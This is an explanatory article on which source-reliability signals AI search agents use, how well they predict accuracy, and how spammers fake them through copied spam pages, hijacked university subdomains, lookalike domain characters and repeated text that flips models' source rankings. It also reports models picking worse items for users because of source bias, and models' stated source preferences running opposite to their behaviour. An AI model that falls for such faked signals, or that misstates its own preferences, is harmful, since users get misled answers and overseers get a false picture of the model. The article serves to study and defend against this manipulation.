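# Proxy signals of source reliability in AI search agents: which ones predict accuracy and how they are faked

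## What is a proxy signal of reliability, and how is its value measured?

A search agent is a language model that searches the web, reads the results, and uses them to answer a question or take an action. It cannot check most of what it reads. For example, it cannot rerun a clinical trial or phone a witness. The agent and its operator (the company or developer that deploys and configures it) therefore rely on visible features of a source, such as its domain name, its rank in the search results, its author's title, and the number of other pages that link to it. A proxy signal is any such feature used in place of checking whether the source's claims are true. Some proxy signals predict accuracy fairly well and others hardly at all, and spammers, fraudsters and propagandists have learned to fake many of them.

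### Ice on a burn

*Overview of the TREC 2021 Health Misinformation Track*, by Clarke, Maistro and Smucker, gives "Should I apply ice to a burn?" as a sample topic. TREC is a long-running series of search evaluations organised by the US standards agency NIST. The track's organisers set the correct answer as no. Cuttle, a burns researcher at the University of Queensland, gives a fuller answer in a review of first aid: cool running water at 2 to 15°C for 20 minutes, applied up to three hours after the injury, and no ice.

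On the web, these signals match accuracy less closely. Cleveland Clinic's *Never Use Ice on Burns* agrees with Cuttle but cites no study and relies on one urgent-care physician. In *Burns*, a short article on the consumer-health site The People's Pharmacy, Graedon also recommends cold water, but adds that even a bad burn hardly reddens after 15 to 30 minutes in a pan of ice water. Graedon cites a 1960 paper in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* on 150 patients, in which immediate cold-water immersion cut the severity of burns and the treatment time by 75%. As described, that paper supports cold water at least as well as it supports ice. Graedon also has a doctorate and once taught in Duke University's nursing school, so an agent that counted references and credentials would choose the wrong advice about ice.

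Scoring the domain would not solve this problem. *Why Cold Water Is Great First Aid for a Burn*, also from The People's Pharmacy, recommends cold water and explicitly not ice water, but a site-wide score would be the same for both articles.

*Ice Pack For Burn*, a page under a Harvard address, looks like search spam, meaning pages or links made to win a search rank they would not otherwise get. Its advice to use cool tap water and no ice pack is sound, but that has nothing to do with the address. A second *Ice Pack For Burn*, under a University of California, Davis address, carries the same text with words swapped for rough synonyms, probably by a program, so that a burn becomes a "suntan" and deeper skin trauma becomes "deeper cutis hurt". An agent that trusted university domains would trust both pages, and one that counted agreeing pages would count the same text twice.

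### Where signals enter an agent's work

Signals of reliability can affect every step between the user's question and the cited answer, and at several of those steps something other than the agent applies them. Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, traced these steps in chat logs donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, and sent the same 1,000 prompts to models from the four companies. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Resilience of LLM-Enhanced Search Engines against Black-Hat SEO Manipulation*, mapped the internal workflow of ten AI search products.

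The agent first decides whether to search at all. It has not yet seen any pages, so this decision can depend only on the topic, the operator's instructions and the model's estimate of whether it can answer without searching. Models vary widely in how often they search. In the trial by Amani and colleagues, GPT-5.3-chat searched for 140 of the 1,000 prompts and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 825.

Next the agent writes queries. At least eight of the ten products that Chen and colleagues examined rewrite the user's words, and in doing so the agent can add a signal of its own by naming a source it favours. One team at TREC appended "Pubmed", the name of the US index of medical papers, to some of its queries. All nine of the team's runs scored below a plain word-matching baseline at finding helpful pages, but the added word may not be the cause, because the team's method was unusual in other ways too.

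The search tool then returns a ranked list. Signals probably have the most influence at this stage, where the agent can't see them, because a search engine may already have weighed links, popularity and spam scores before the model sees any titles. Amani and colleagues found that ChatGPT's search tool returned about 14 addresses per query and DeepSeek's about 5, and that ten domains supplied 21% of ChatGPT's results and 32% of Grok's. Reddit and YouTube dominated the results on both platforms but did not appear in Claude's. Some products also let the operator confine searches to a list of approved domains. This amounts to a source prior, a reliability score given to a source before anyone reads its content, with a value of one for approved domains and zero for all others.

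The agent chooses which search results to open by their titles, addresses, dates and snippets. The pages themselves provide further signals, such as the author's credentials, the references and the tone. The order in which the agent receives the pages also acts as a signal, though an unintended one. *HealthContradict* (Zhang, Bornet and colleagues, 2025) contains 920 test cases, each with a health question, a correct page and an incorrect one. GPT-4o, a 2024 model that newer ones have surpassed, answered 77.5% of cases correctly from memory, 97.5% with the correct page and 64.5% with the incorrect page. Given both pages, it answered 94.5% correctly when the correct page came first and 81.1% when the incorrect page came first. Meditron3-8B, a small medical model, scored almost the same in either order.

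Search agents commonly fail by blending conflicting sources into one unqualified conclusion. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) includes this failure as a separate label in its scheme for grading agents' work. But noticing a conflict doesn't resolve it. *ConflictScore* (2026), a measure of how models handle contradictory evidence, treats every retrieved document as equally reliable. In a small side experiment, a model rated each document's trustworthiness before rewriting its answers, and its score on a truthfulness test rose only from 85.03 to 85.19. The experiment doesn't show whether the ratings were poor or the answers had little left to gain from them.

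Finally, the user reads the agent's citations as a signal. The share of retrieved URLs that agents cited ranged from under 2% on Grok to 34% on DeepSeek, and the cited pages came from more popular domains than the retrieved pages as a whole. Amani and colleagues call these domains more "authoritative", but they measured this with the Tranco list, which ranks sites by popularity. The citations are also incomplete. On ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, 14% to 53% of the claims in answers matched pages that the agent had retrieved but not cited.

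### Accuracy, authority, credibility and relevance

People often mistake popularity for authority, and authority for truth. A few definitions help prevent this. A page is accurate if its claims are true, judged by a standard independent of the signal being tested. Authority is a source's standing, which can be measured by links, reputation or institutional status. Credibility is how believable a reader finds the page. Relevance is how closely the page bears on the question.

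Graedon's article on burns has the last three of these. It answers the question directly, it reads as credible because it includes a named expert, a journal reference and first-hand experience, and its author has standing from a radio show and syndicated newspaper columns. But its sentence about ice water goes against the best current advice, while its advice to run cold water over a minor burn does not. Strictly, then, accuracy is a property of individual claims, and calling a whole page accurate is shorthand that fails for pages like this one.

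TREC's organisers separated credibility from correctness in their grading. Assessors rated each page for usefulness, for whether it supported or discouraged the treatment, and for credibility, without consulting the official answer. TREC (2021) told them to ignore correctness when judging usefulness, because people who encounter misinformation find it useful and don't recognise it as false. Clarke and colleagues then combined the ratings into a single scale. The top grade, 12, went to very useful, correct pages with excellent credibility. The bottom grade, −3, went to useful, incorrect pages with excellent credibility, while an incorrect page with low credibility got −1. Credibility raises a correct page's grade and lowers an incorrect page's, because people are more likely to act on a page that seems credible.

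The same evaluation included a baseline system that ranked pages by relevance alone, using BM25, a standard formula that rewards matching words. It made no attempt to prefer correct pages, and its ranking was closer to the ideal list of harmful pages than to the ideal list of helpful ones, scoring 0.144 and 0.122 respectively on a measure of similarity between rankings. Relevance also swayed the language models of a few years ago. In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) gave models pairs of conflicting passages on questions such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. Opening a passage with a line stating that it was about the question made models side with it substantially more often, but adding scientific references did not.

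### The likelihood ratio

How much should a signal move an agent's opinion of a page? Philosophers asked the same about witnesses long before there was a web. Fallis (2004), in *On Verifying the Accuracy of Information*, argued that their work on testimony, David Hume's and Alvin Goldman's above all, can help with recorded information, websites included. Hume's view was that testimony earns its weight from experience, because we have found that reports of a given kind usually match the facts. Bayes' rule turns that thought into arithmetic:

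posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds that a page is accurate before anyone looks at the signal. The likelihood ratio is the share of accurate pages that show the signal divided by the share of inaccurate pages that show it. A ratio of 1 means the signal doesn't change the odds that the page is accurate, and a ratio below 1 means it lowers them.

As a hypothetical example, suppose that 70% of the pages an agent retrieves are accurate, and that a reliability badge appears on 90% of the accurate pages and 30% of the inaccurate ones. The prior odds that a page is accurate are 70 to 30, or about 2.33, and the badge's likelihood ratio is 90/30 = 3. Multiplying the two gives posterior odds of 7 to 1, so a page with the badge has an 87.5% chance of being accurate. Counting pages gives the same result. Out of 1,000 pages, 630 of the 700 accurate ones and 90 of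 the 300 inaccurate ones have the badge, so 630 of the 720 pages with the badge, or 87.5%, are accurate.

The absence of a signal is also evidence, with its own ratio. The badge is missing from 10% of accurate pages and 70% of inaccurate ones, so the ratio is 10/70, or one seventh. A missing badge therefore lowers the odds that a page is accurate from 2.33 to 0.33, which is a probability of 25%.

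If fakers start using the badge and it appears on 85% of inaccurate pages, the ratio falls to 90/85, or about 1.06. A page with the badge is then accurate with probability 71%, barely above the agent's initial 70%.

| | Badge present | Badge absent |
|---|---|---|
| 30% of inaccurate pages have the badge | 87.5% | 25% |
| 85% of inaccurate pages have the badge | 71% | 61% |

A missing badge still means something after the faking, but less, and the agent sees fewer such pages: 115 in 1,000, down from 280.

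When few accurate pages carry a signal, its absence is only weak evidence that a page is inaccurate. If 20% of accurate pages and 1% of inaccurate ones have some mark, the ratio is 20, and a page with the mark is accurate with probability 98%. A page without it is still accurate with probability 65%. An agent that required the mark would reject 80% of the accurate pages.

Language models may not do this calculation unprompted. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) tested whether models' confidence shifts as Bayesian reasoning requires when the evidence varies in quality, including evidence from an anonymous online post. The models did well when the evidence was purely helpful. Conflicting evidence tended to lower their confidence, but the effect was not statistically significant.

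Estimating the ratio from real data requires a sample of pages, a verdict on the accuracy of each, and a count of how many accurate and inaccurate pages show the signal. The hard part is judging accuracy independently of the signal. Under the TREC (2020) guidelines, assessors used outward signs to judge credibility, marking personal blogs, forum posts and advice from non-experts as not credible. They also checked whether a page contradicted well-known medical consensus, which is partly a check on accuracy. Anyone who used those credibility grades to predict accuracy would therefore find some correlation created by the instructions.

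### Why the ratio does not travel

A likelihood ratio applies to a particular population of pages and can change with the topic. References to journals may help separate good health pages from bad ones but be no help with headphone reviews, which hardly ever have them. The prior probability that a page is accurate also varies by topic. On a subject where only 20% of retrieved pages are accurate, the unforged badge, with its ratio of 3, raises the probability that a page is accurate to just 43%.

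Who writes the inaccurate pages matters at least as much. Some writers are honestly mistaken and make no effort to display a badge, while others want a machine or a reader to believe them. Suppose that the honest writers show the badge 30% of the time and the deceivers 95% of the time. If deceivers write a tenth of the inaccurate pages, the badge appears on about 37% of those pages and the ratio is still 2.5. If deceivers write 85% of them, the badge appears on about 85%, as in the example above where it had lost its value. A ratio measured on trivia questions, where nobody gains from a wrong answer, will therefore overstate the signal's value for questions about loans, supplements or elections.

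A signal's value also depends on how the search tool has already filtered the pages an agent judges. If the tool filtered heavily on domain reputation, the remaining pages differ little in reputation, and the prior probability that a page is accurate already reflects most of the information in that signal. An agent that then favours well-known domains among the results is counting the same evidence twice.

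### Counting the same evidence twice

Double counting of this sort is an easy mistake, and it can seriously distort the agent's estimate of a page's accuracy. Suppose a page has a 70% chance of being accurate before the agent considers two signals, each with a ratio of 3. If the signals are independent, meaning that the presence of one doesn't change how likely the other is among accurate pages or among inaccurate pages, the agent can multiply the ratios to get 9, which raises the chance to about 95%. If the second signal always accompanies the first, it adds a factor of 1, and the chance stays at the 87.5% given by the first signal alone. In general, the second signal's ratio should be calculated only from pages that already show the first. If the first signal is a strong domain and the second is a high rank, that ratio is how much more often accurate pages with a strong domain rank high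 than inaccurate pages with a strong domain do.

Most of the familiar signals overlap. A famous institution attracts links, links raise its pages in search results, and pages near the top attract readers who link to them. An agent that treats domain, rank and link count as separate evidence may therefore be counting fame three times. Copying similarly makes agreement between pages weaker evidence, as the Harvard and Davis texts show. Once an agent has read one of them, the other has a ratio of about 1, so it adds almost no evidence.

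### What it costs to fake

Whether a signal keeps its ratio depends mostly on its forging cost, which is what someone without a reliable source must spend to display it. Economists and biologists worked out the principle separately in the 1970s. Michael Spence argued in "Job Market Signaling" (1973) that even if anyone may enrol, a degree separates able workers from less able ones provided that the able ones need less money and effort to earn it. Amotz Zahavi argued in 1975 that an extravagant trait such as the peacock's tail can be an honest sign of quality because a weak bird could not survive the handicap of carrying it. In Spence's account, a signal is not honest just because it is expensive; it must be more expensive for those who lack the quality it indicates.

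Judith Donath applied the idea to online life in "Identity and Deception in the Virtual Community" (1999), using a distinction from biology. An assessment signal requires the quality it indicates, as lifting a heavy weight requires strength. A conventional signal is linked to the quality only by custom, like a powerlifter's T-shirt, which anyone can buy. Much of what a search agent can see on a page is closer to a conventional signal, because an author biography or a list of references takes only a minute to type.

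A university web address is harder for an honest outsider to get, but attackers can take one over without any advanced technique. *Dangling CNAMEs* (Rudgers, 2026) describes a campaign in which attackers took over subdomains of UC Berkeley, Columbia and Washington University in St. Louis and filled them with pornography, scams and malware. A CNAME record is an entry in the internet's address directory that points one name to another, often at an outside hosting service. If a university stops using the service but forgets to delete the record, whoever claims the abandoned spot can publish under the university's name. The two ice-pack pages may have been published some other way. One hijacked address can hold thousands of pages, so each page takes very little effort.

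Fakers are deterred only if forging a signal costs more than they expect to gain from it, and that gain rises with the weight agents give the signal. If a badge raises the chance that an agent repeats a claim by two percentage points, and each repetition is worth $10 to the faker, the badge is worth 20 cents per query. A badge that costs $50 to forge then pays for itself after 250 queries. If agents come to trust the badge five times as much, it pays for itself after 50.

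In 1975 Charles Goodhart, then an economist at the Bank of England, observed of money supply targets that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. Any ratio measured for a search agent can therefore go out of date. In the invented example, the badge lost nearly all its value even though honest publishers changed nothing. An operator still using last year's ratio would estimate 87.5% when the true figure was 71%, until someone checked a fresh sample of pages.

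## Which signals do language models and their operators rely on?

Researchers infer how much weight a model gives to a source's name from the model's choices, because they can't read it from the code. They show the model two texts, change one feature, and count how often the choice changes. In 2024, Wan, Wallace and Klein varied a passage's relevance and style but not its publisher. The models they tested are now several generations old, so their result is of historical interest. Later researchers varied the publisher and found that models tend to pick text attributed to a government body or well-known outlet over equivalent text attributed to a less prominent source, but that a single repetition can reverse this preference.

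In this research, a model "prefers" a source if it picks that source's text or products more often than equivalent ones from other sources. The word implies nothing about what the model believes.

### The same story under different names

*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve small and mid-sized models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4.1 mini, Phi-4 and several versions of Llama and Qwen. In the direct tests, the model chose the better of two named news outlets, journals or online shops. In the indirect tests, it chose which of two articles it would publish. The articles told the same story in different words, and each appeared under an outlet's name. Each source was compared with every other equally often, and its score was the share of comparisons it won. A model that judged only the articles' text would give every source a score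 near 50%.

The larger models' scores spread well away from 50%, most widely for news outlets, and these models largely agreed on the ranking. The smallest Llama and Qwen models showed little preference. Shared training data may explain the agreement, but the ranking does not simply follow how often each outlet's name occurs near the phrase "journalistic standards". Khan and colleagues counted these occurrences in ten large training corpora and found that Fox News had a high count but a low rank, while CNN and the BBC had low counts but high ranks.

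The preferences also depended on the subject, so the models were not just ranking names by fame. They chose a paper labelled *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time when it was about health and 19% of the time when it was about computer vision. They chose Best Buy, an electronics chain, in 97% of electronics comparisons and 51% of grocery comparisons.

When two articles have the same content, the outlet's name is the only evidence left, so it is sensible for an agent to pick the outlet with the better record. Khan and colleagues did not measure whether the preferred outlets are more accurate, and they take no position on whether the preferences are desirable. A preference does harm when the name outweighs real differences between the texts, or when the name is false.

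Khan and colleagues tested models on 3,855 news events from AllSides, a US website that collects left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning coverage of the same event. For each event, the models picked one of three articles, first with the outlets hidden, then with the outlets shown, and then with the outlet names swapped but the text unchanged. Showing the outlets changed the choices substantially. Swapping the names changed them again, and a right-leaning article was more likely to be picked when it was attributed to a left-leaning or centrist outlet. The models picked right-leaning articles less often even when the outlets were hidden, and the outlet names widened that gap. Some of what earlier researchers measured as political bias in models may therefore be a preference for certain outlets.

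Khan and colleagues also told the models not to favour any particular news source. This barely changed the choices, and in some cases the preference for left-leaning and centrist articles grew. Instructions worked much better in a second experiment, where models chose between sellers of the same product on Amazon. When told to put price first, GPT-4.1 nano picked the cheapest offer 70% of the time, up from 48.4%. When told to put speed first, it picked the fastest delivery 69.3% of the time, up from 53.9%. The price instruction may have worked better because the model could look up the price in each offer, whereas the models were only told what to ignore in the news task, not what to use instead. The two tasks also differ in other ways.

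### Credentials and lookalike names

Most pages come from sources that were not in a model's training data, so its response to credentials may matter more than its response to famous names. Khan and colleagues replaced the names with credentials to test which credentials the models would use. The h5-index had the most consistent effect. It is the largest number *h* such that *h* of a journal's articles from the last five full years have at least *h* citations each. Every model favoured the higher h5-index in both direct and indirect tests.

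Follower counts on X, formerly Twitter, had no such consistent effect. GPT-4.1 mini favoured outlets with fewer followers when asked to compare them directly, but those with more when it chose between articles. Models also often treated an outlet's age differently when it was written as "established in" a given year rather than as the equivalent number of "years old", though the two phrases carry the same information. If an operator supplies credentials to help an agent judge unfamiliar sites, the result may therefore depend on the wording.

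In the same experiments, models usually gave an outlet similar scores under its brand name, web address and social media handle if these looked alike. Scores could diverge when the names looked different. GPT-4.1 nano chose Associated Press Fact Check 80% of the time under that name, but only 53% of the time as @apfactcheck and 51% of the time under the account's address on X. Khan and colleagues think impersonators could exploit this. If models favor names that resemble the brand name, a fake account that spells out the agency's full name could do better than the real one, though the researchers did not test this with a fake account.

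### Governments, newspapers and strangers

When a model judges a real outlet, it's hard to tell whether it is responding to the *type* of source or to what it has learned about that particular outlet. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) avoided this problem in *Whose Facts Win?* by inventing both the facts and the sources. They started with 373 fictional people, buildings, organisations and other entities, and changed one fact at a time, such as a date of birth, to produce 7,440 pairs of tables that disagreed on a single point. They then attributed the tables to a town's civil registry, a local newspaper, a private person, or a social media user with a name like @GrantedMortal7505. Finally, they asked thirteen open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run), with 3 to 72 billion parameters, which version was right.

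The measure compares a model's answer with and without the sources:

source preference = P(A | sources shown) − P(A | sources hidden)

P(A) is the probability that the model gives to version A. Suppose it gives A 52% when neither table has a source, and 70% when A comes from the registry and B from the social media user. The preference for the registry is then 18 percentage points. Subtracting the 52% removes any preference for A unrelated to the source. Schuster and colleagues also presented every pair in both orders and averaged the results, because models tend to favour an option for its position.

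The models ranked government bodies first, newspapers second, and private people and social media users last. Eleven of the thirteen ranked both government bodies and newspapers above both groups of individuals. All thirteen also preferred a table with any source to one marked "No source available", even if the source was just a handle made of random words and digits. Anyone can easily make up such a handle, so this may be the easiest signal to fake.

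All the models also leaned towards the newspaper with the larger circulation and the user with more followers. Khan and colleagues found a less consistent effect for followers, which may be because their models were judging the journalism of outlets identified only by a number, while these were settling a factual dispute between invented accounts. Most models leaned slightly towards people with academic titles, older people and women.

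A model's answers about which sources it considers credible do not always match its behaviour. Schuster and colleagues compared the two for 15 contrasts between sources in each of 13 models, or 195 cases. In 139 cases the stated preference had the same direction as the behaviour and was stronger. In 38, about a fifth, the stated preference was significant but opposite to the behaviour, so an operator who audited an agent by questioning it would get the direction wrong.

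When two equally plausible tables are shown without sources, the right answer is that there is no way to tell which is correct. When Schuster and colleagues added that option, nine of the thirteen models gave it an average probability of 20% or less, and only one, Qwen2.5 32B, gave it more than half. Showing the sources changed these probabilities only slightly for most models.

### Repeating a weak source

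The ranking was easy to overturn. Schuster and colleagues tested one government table against social media users in three setups that separate the number of sources from the number of times the text appears.

| Condition | What supports the social media version | Average change in preference |
|---|---|---|
| Two-table majority | Two identical tables, each from a different user | 33.9 points |
| One-table majority | A single table credited to two users | 6.2 points |
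| Repetition | The same user's table, shown twice | 30.0 points |

The baseline for this change is a conflict between one government table and one social media user's table. When the social media version appeared twice, all thirteen models switched to it, and it made little difference whether the second copy came from a different user. When a single copy was attributed to two users, the models still preferred the government's version. They were responding to the repeated text more than to the number of users behind it. Psychologists have documented a similar weakness in people, the illusory truth effect, in which repeated statements seem truer.

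This is double counting, since the second copy adds no evidence. An agent with this weakness could favor a forum post over a health ministry because the search tool returned the post twice.

A prompt that told the models to assess the credibility of each side's sources and to disregard simple repetition pulled them back towards the government, but in most cases not far enough to restore the original ranking. Schuster and colleagues then tried retraining Gemma 3 4B, one of their smallest models. They kept a frozen copy as the teacher and trained a second copy, the student, to minimise

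L = 0.2 × D(teacher, no repeat ‖ student, no repeat) + 0.8 × D(teacher, no repeat ‖ student, repeat)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The first term keeps the student's ordinary answers close to the teacher's. The second penalises the student if its answer when given a repeated table differs from that of a teacher given each table once. This trains the student to disregard repeats, but not to identify which source is right.

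The student model's training used newspapers and private people as sources, and the test used governments and social media users, which were not in the training data. With a prompt about credibility added, the effect of repetition fell from 33.2 points to 7.2 in contests between a government and a social media user. In contests between a government and no source at all, it fell from 45.9 points to 9.6, while the preference for the government fell from 29.6 points to 21.5. In this one small model, the repair removed most of the repetition effect but somewhat weakened the original preference.

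The setting was artificial in ways that matter for a search agent. Deleting duplicate tables would have solved the problem just as well, but that is harder on the web, where a copy rarely matches its original word for word. Schuster and colleagues also took the probabilities directly from the answer letters and allowed no step-by-step reasoning, which current agents commonly use. They don't know whether the repair works on realistic conflicts, and it is unclear how large the repetition effect is in an agent that reasons first.

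### Shops, hotels and papers on the live web

In a real search, an agent may prefer one site because what it offers is better. In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) accounted for this by matching results. They gave 12 agent models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash, 4,822 requests for products, hotels or scholarly papers. The agents wrote their own queries, received up to ten web results for each, and chose from them. A separate model then checked which of the user's requirements each result met, with web addresses and site names removed. In a sample, human annotators agreed with that model about as well as they agreed with each other.

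Song and colleagues compared only results from the same list that met exactly the same requirements. They also ran every list once in each rotation, so that each result appeared once in every position. From these comparisons they estimated a rating β for each source, centred so that an average source has a rating of 0, and turned it into a preference score:

τ = (e^β − 1) / (e^β + 1 + ν·e^(β/2))

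The parameter ν allows for ties, in which the agent picks both items or neither. If a source has a rating of 1 and ν is 2, for example, τ is about 0.24, which means the agent would pick that source's items about 24 percentage points more often than an average source's.

Every model preferred some sources and avoided others in all three domains, and their preferences were mostly similar. All twelve preferred Walmart, but only two preferred Target, another general retailer. Ten preferred Booking.com, and half avoided its rival Expedia.

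These source preferences can lead agents to pick worse items for users. Song and colleagues looked at pairs in which one item met one requirement fewer than the other. In cases where the agent picked exactly one of the two, it picked the worse item 68% of the time (the median across models and domains) when that item came from a preferred source and the better one came from an avoided source. When the sources were swapped, it picked the worse item 2% of the time. The figure was 19% when both sources were neutral, so the source can more than triple these errors or almost eliminate them.

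To find out how much of this came from the label, Song and colleagues hid the web addresses and site names. Restoring them raised the average score of preferred sources by 5.8 points and lowered that of avoided sources by 5.9. In nine of the eleven models they compared, the web address alone accounted for more than 80% of this widening of the gap. Some preference remained with both hidden, perhaps because the items differed in ways that the list of requirements missed. The team then swapped the labels within matched pairs. An item did better under a preferred source's label than under an avoided one's in every model and domain, although a few of the hotel results were not statistically significant. For shopping, the difference ranged from 19 points in GPT-5.4 nano to 65 in Llama 4 Maverick.

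The agent's preference for Amazon may be partly defensible. A buyer can infer something about returns and delivery from Amazon's name that the listing may leave out, and Song and colleagues found that sources whose items met requirements well tended to have higher preference scores. This defence is weaker when the agent can see that an item fails a stated requirement, because a shop's general record is a much weaker reason to expect a good item once the agent has read the item's description.

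A model can pick up such a habit from a correlation in its training data. Song and colleagues trained three models to choose the better of two products from shops with invented names. When one shop had the better product in 80% of the training pairs, the trained models picked that shop 70% to 75% of the time even when the two products were equally good. They picked it 25% to 29% of the time when it had the better product in 20% of the training pairs, and about 50% of the time when the split was even. Balanced training also removed an existing preference for Amazon over eBay, Etsy and AliExpress. The researchers had rewarded only good choices, so a developer can make a model prefer certain sources without intending to.

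The habit is stronger when a listing omits information. When a request set a price limit and the listings gave no price, the agents sometimes justified their choice by saying that the preferred shop is usually cheap. Adding the same acceptable price to both listings lowered the preferred shop's share in all five models that Song and colleagues tested, by 3 to 28 points. Telling the agents that the web address has no bearing on price had almost no effect. Telling them that the other shop is usually cheap cut the share by 7 to 23 points. This last instruction offsets one bias with another, and an operator who used it would have to know which shop the model avoids and be willing to make a claim that may be false.

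### Do deployed agents cite popular sites or obscure ones?

In donated conversations from products in use, Amani and colleagues found that agents' citations favoured popular domains on every platform, though 84% of the 171,264 conversations came from ChatGPT. About 5% or less of the cited addresses came from the model's memory rather than the search results, and these favoured popular domains even more strongly.

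Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025) reported in *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* that AI search products other than ChatGPT cite less popular domains than traditional search engines return. They sent 55,936 queries, mostly built from trending topics in the summer of 2025, to six AI search products and to Google and Bing. They then looked up each cited domain in the Tranco popularity list, where 1 is the most popular site.

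| Search product | Median rank | Mean rank |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 746 | 41,428 |
| Bing | 2,412 | 48,125 |
| ChatGPT | 713 | 40,442 |
| Perplexity | 1,362 | 48,208 |
| Google AI Mode | 1,809 | 43,119 |
| Grok | 2,507 | 42,847 |
| Gemini | 3,805 | 64,121 |
| Copilot | 3,912 | 69,054 |

Their conclusion holds against Google. It is mixed against Bing, because ChatGPT, Perplexity and Google AI Mode all cite more popular sites than Bing does, as measured by median rank.

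Most of the apparent conflict comes from the baselines. Amani and colleagues compared the pages an agent cites with the pages its own search tool returned. Zhang and colleagues compared the cited pages with what Google or Bing shows a person. Suppose that Google's first page has a median popularity rank of 750, the agent's search tool returns pages with a median of 4,000, and the model cites the better-known ones, with a median of 2,500. The agent then favours the more popular sites in its own results but still cites less popular sites than Google shows. If this is what happens, the model's bias towards popular sites partly offsets its search tool's tendency to return less popular ones.

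The mix of products also matters. ChatGPT supplied most of the donated conversations, and it was the exception in the comparison by Zhang and colleagues. *Characterizing Web Search in The Age of Generative AI* (2025) also distinguishes OpenAI's model with a search tool, whose cited domains had a median rank of 1,124, against 2,352 for Google's ordinary results. But that median covers only sites in the top million, and a smaller share of the model's sources than of Google's ranked that high. The model's sources can therefore look more or less popular than Google's, depending on whether researchers count sites outside the top million.

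Other comparisons with Google also found, like Zhang and colleagues, that AI search draws on less popular sites, though the size of the gap varies. *The Rise of AI Search* (2026) used a different popularity list and found that 23.3% of the domains cited in Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above the ordinary results, fell outside the top million, against 21.2% for the ordinary results. In *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, Grossman, Smith and colleagues (2026) sent 11,500 queries to Google's ordinary search, AI Overviews and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Ordinary search was significantly more likely to return popular sites and government and educational sites, while the AI products returned more pages from Google's own sites. On average, fewer than a fifth of the sources returned by any two of the three appeared in both.

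The government result seems to conflict with the work of Schuster and colleagues, in which models ranked government sources highest. But a model can only prefer a government page if it receives that page. Grossman and colleagues also found that sites which block Google's AI crawler appear less often in AI Overviews, even though the Overviews still have access to their content. They point out that reputable publishers often block such crawlers. Part of the drift towards obscure sites may therefore begin with publishers' decisions to block crawlers, before a model evaluates any sources.

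Zhang and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish domains that only AI products cited from domains that only Google and Bing returned. The most useful features were popularity rank and the number of outgoing links. AI products cited less popular sites with more outgoing links. The pages they cited were also somewhat easier to read and had more deeply structured code. These findings are correlations, and the researchers did not alter pages to test whether the features affect citation. If outgoing links or simpler prose do make citation more likely, they would be easy to fake, since a publisher could quickly add links or simplify its text.

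### What operators tell the model

Operators can try to change these habits through the system prompt, the instructions that a model receives before the user's first message. Companies don't always publish these prompts in full, but users have extracted many of them, and the developer Ásgeir Thor Johnson keeps a public collection. The search instructions that users extracted from Claude in 2025 were to favour original sources, such as company blogs, peer-reviewed papers and government sites, over aggregators, and to skip forums unless they were specifically relevant. This ranking by type of source resembles the one that Schuster and colleagues measured, except that it treats a company's blog as a good source, even about the company's own products.

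It is unclear how much difference such a line makes. As noted earlier, Claude's search tool returned no Reddit results, so the model had none to skip. The best available evidence on instructions of this kind is about when to search, not which sources to use. Amani and colleagues took the search instructions from the extracted prompts of three OpenAI models and gave each model the others' instructions. Out of 1,000 prompts, o4-mini searched for 634 under its own instructions and 478 under those of GPT-5.3-chat. GPT-5.3-chat searched for 140 under its own instructions and only 169 under those of o4-mini. The instructions had an effect, but the differences between the models were larger. Given how little the "do not be biased" instruction achieved, an operator should test a line about sources before relying on it.

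### Lists of permitted and blocked sites

A domain list is a firmer control because it acts on the search tool and does not depend on the model following an instruction. Anthropic's developer guide, *Web search tool*, describes two such settings. `allowed_domains` limits results to the listed sites, and `blocked_domains` excludes the listed sites. A request that uses both returns an error. Posit's *tool_web_search*, part of a software library that works with models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, has the same two settings, and both are empty by default. Unless the operator fills one in, the agent can receive pages from any site the search engine returns.

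A block list stops only the sites that someone has already caught, and a spammer can register a new domain for a few dollars. An allow list keeps those new domains out, but it also rejects every accurate page on a site the operator didn't think to include. Allow lists work best for narrow tasks. An agent that answers questions about one country's tax rules may need only a handful of sites, while a general-purpose agent would need far more.

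An allow list also admits everything under each entry. Anthropic accepts a path after the domain, so an operator can admit example.com/blog without the rest of the site. According to *anthropic server tools*, a set of notes on a third-party site, an entry for a whole domain includes its subdomains, while an entry for a specific subdomain covers only that subdomain. An operator who allowed berkeley.edu would therefore have admitted any of the hijacked Berkeley subdomains that the search engine had indexed. Listing only the department or library that the agent needs avoids most of this problem but makes the list longer.

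A large organisation can set a list for all its developers. According to the notes, an individual request can narrow that list but cannot add to it. This prevents a careless developer from opening the agent to the whole web, but any mistake in the central list affects every agent the organisation runs.

The notes warn about lookalike characters. Replacing the first "a" in amazon.com with a Cyrillic "а" produces a different address that looks identical on the screen. An operator who pasted that address into an allow list would admit the lookalike site and exclude the real shop. In a block list, the same mistake would fail to block the site the operator meant to exclude. The notes advise using only ASCII characters, the basic set that includes unaccented Latin letters and digits. That rule catches the Cyrillic letter, but not a zero in place of the letter "o".

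## Do the cues people use to judge a web page predict its accuracy?

An allow list settles which sites an agent may read, but the agent still has to judge the pages on those sites. Researchers who study how people judge web pages use the word "cues" for proxy signals visible on the page, such as its layout, author's name, date or quality seal. Some have studied which cues make readers believe a page, while others have checked pages against medical guidelines or known answers to see which cues go with accuracy. The cues readers rely on don't closely match the ones that predict accuracy. Readers say they look for a recent date and a medically qualified author, but when researchers tested these two cues, they predicted accuracy weakly or not at all.

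### What makes readers believe a page

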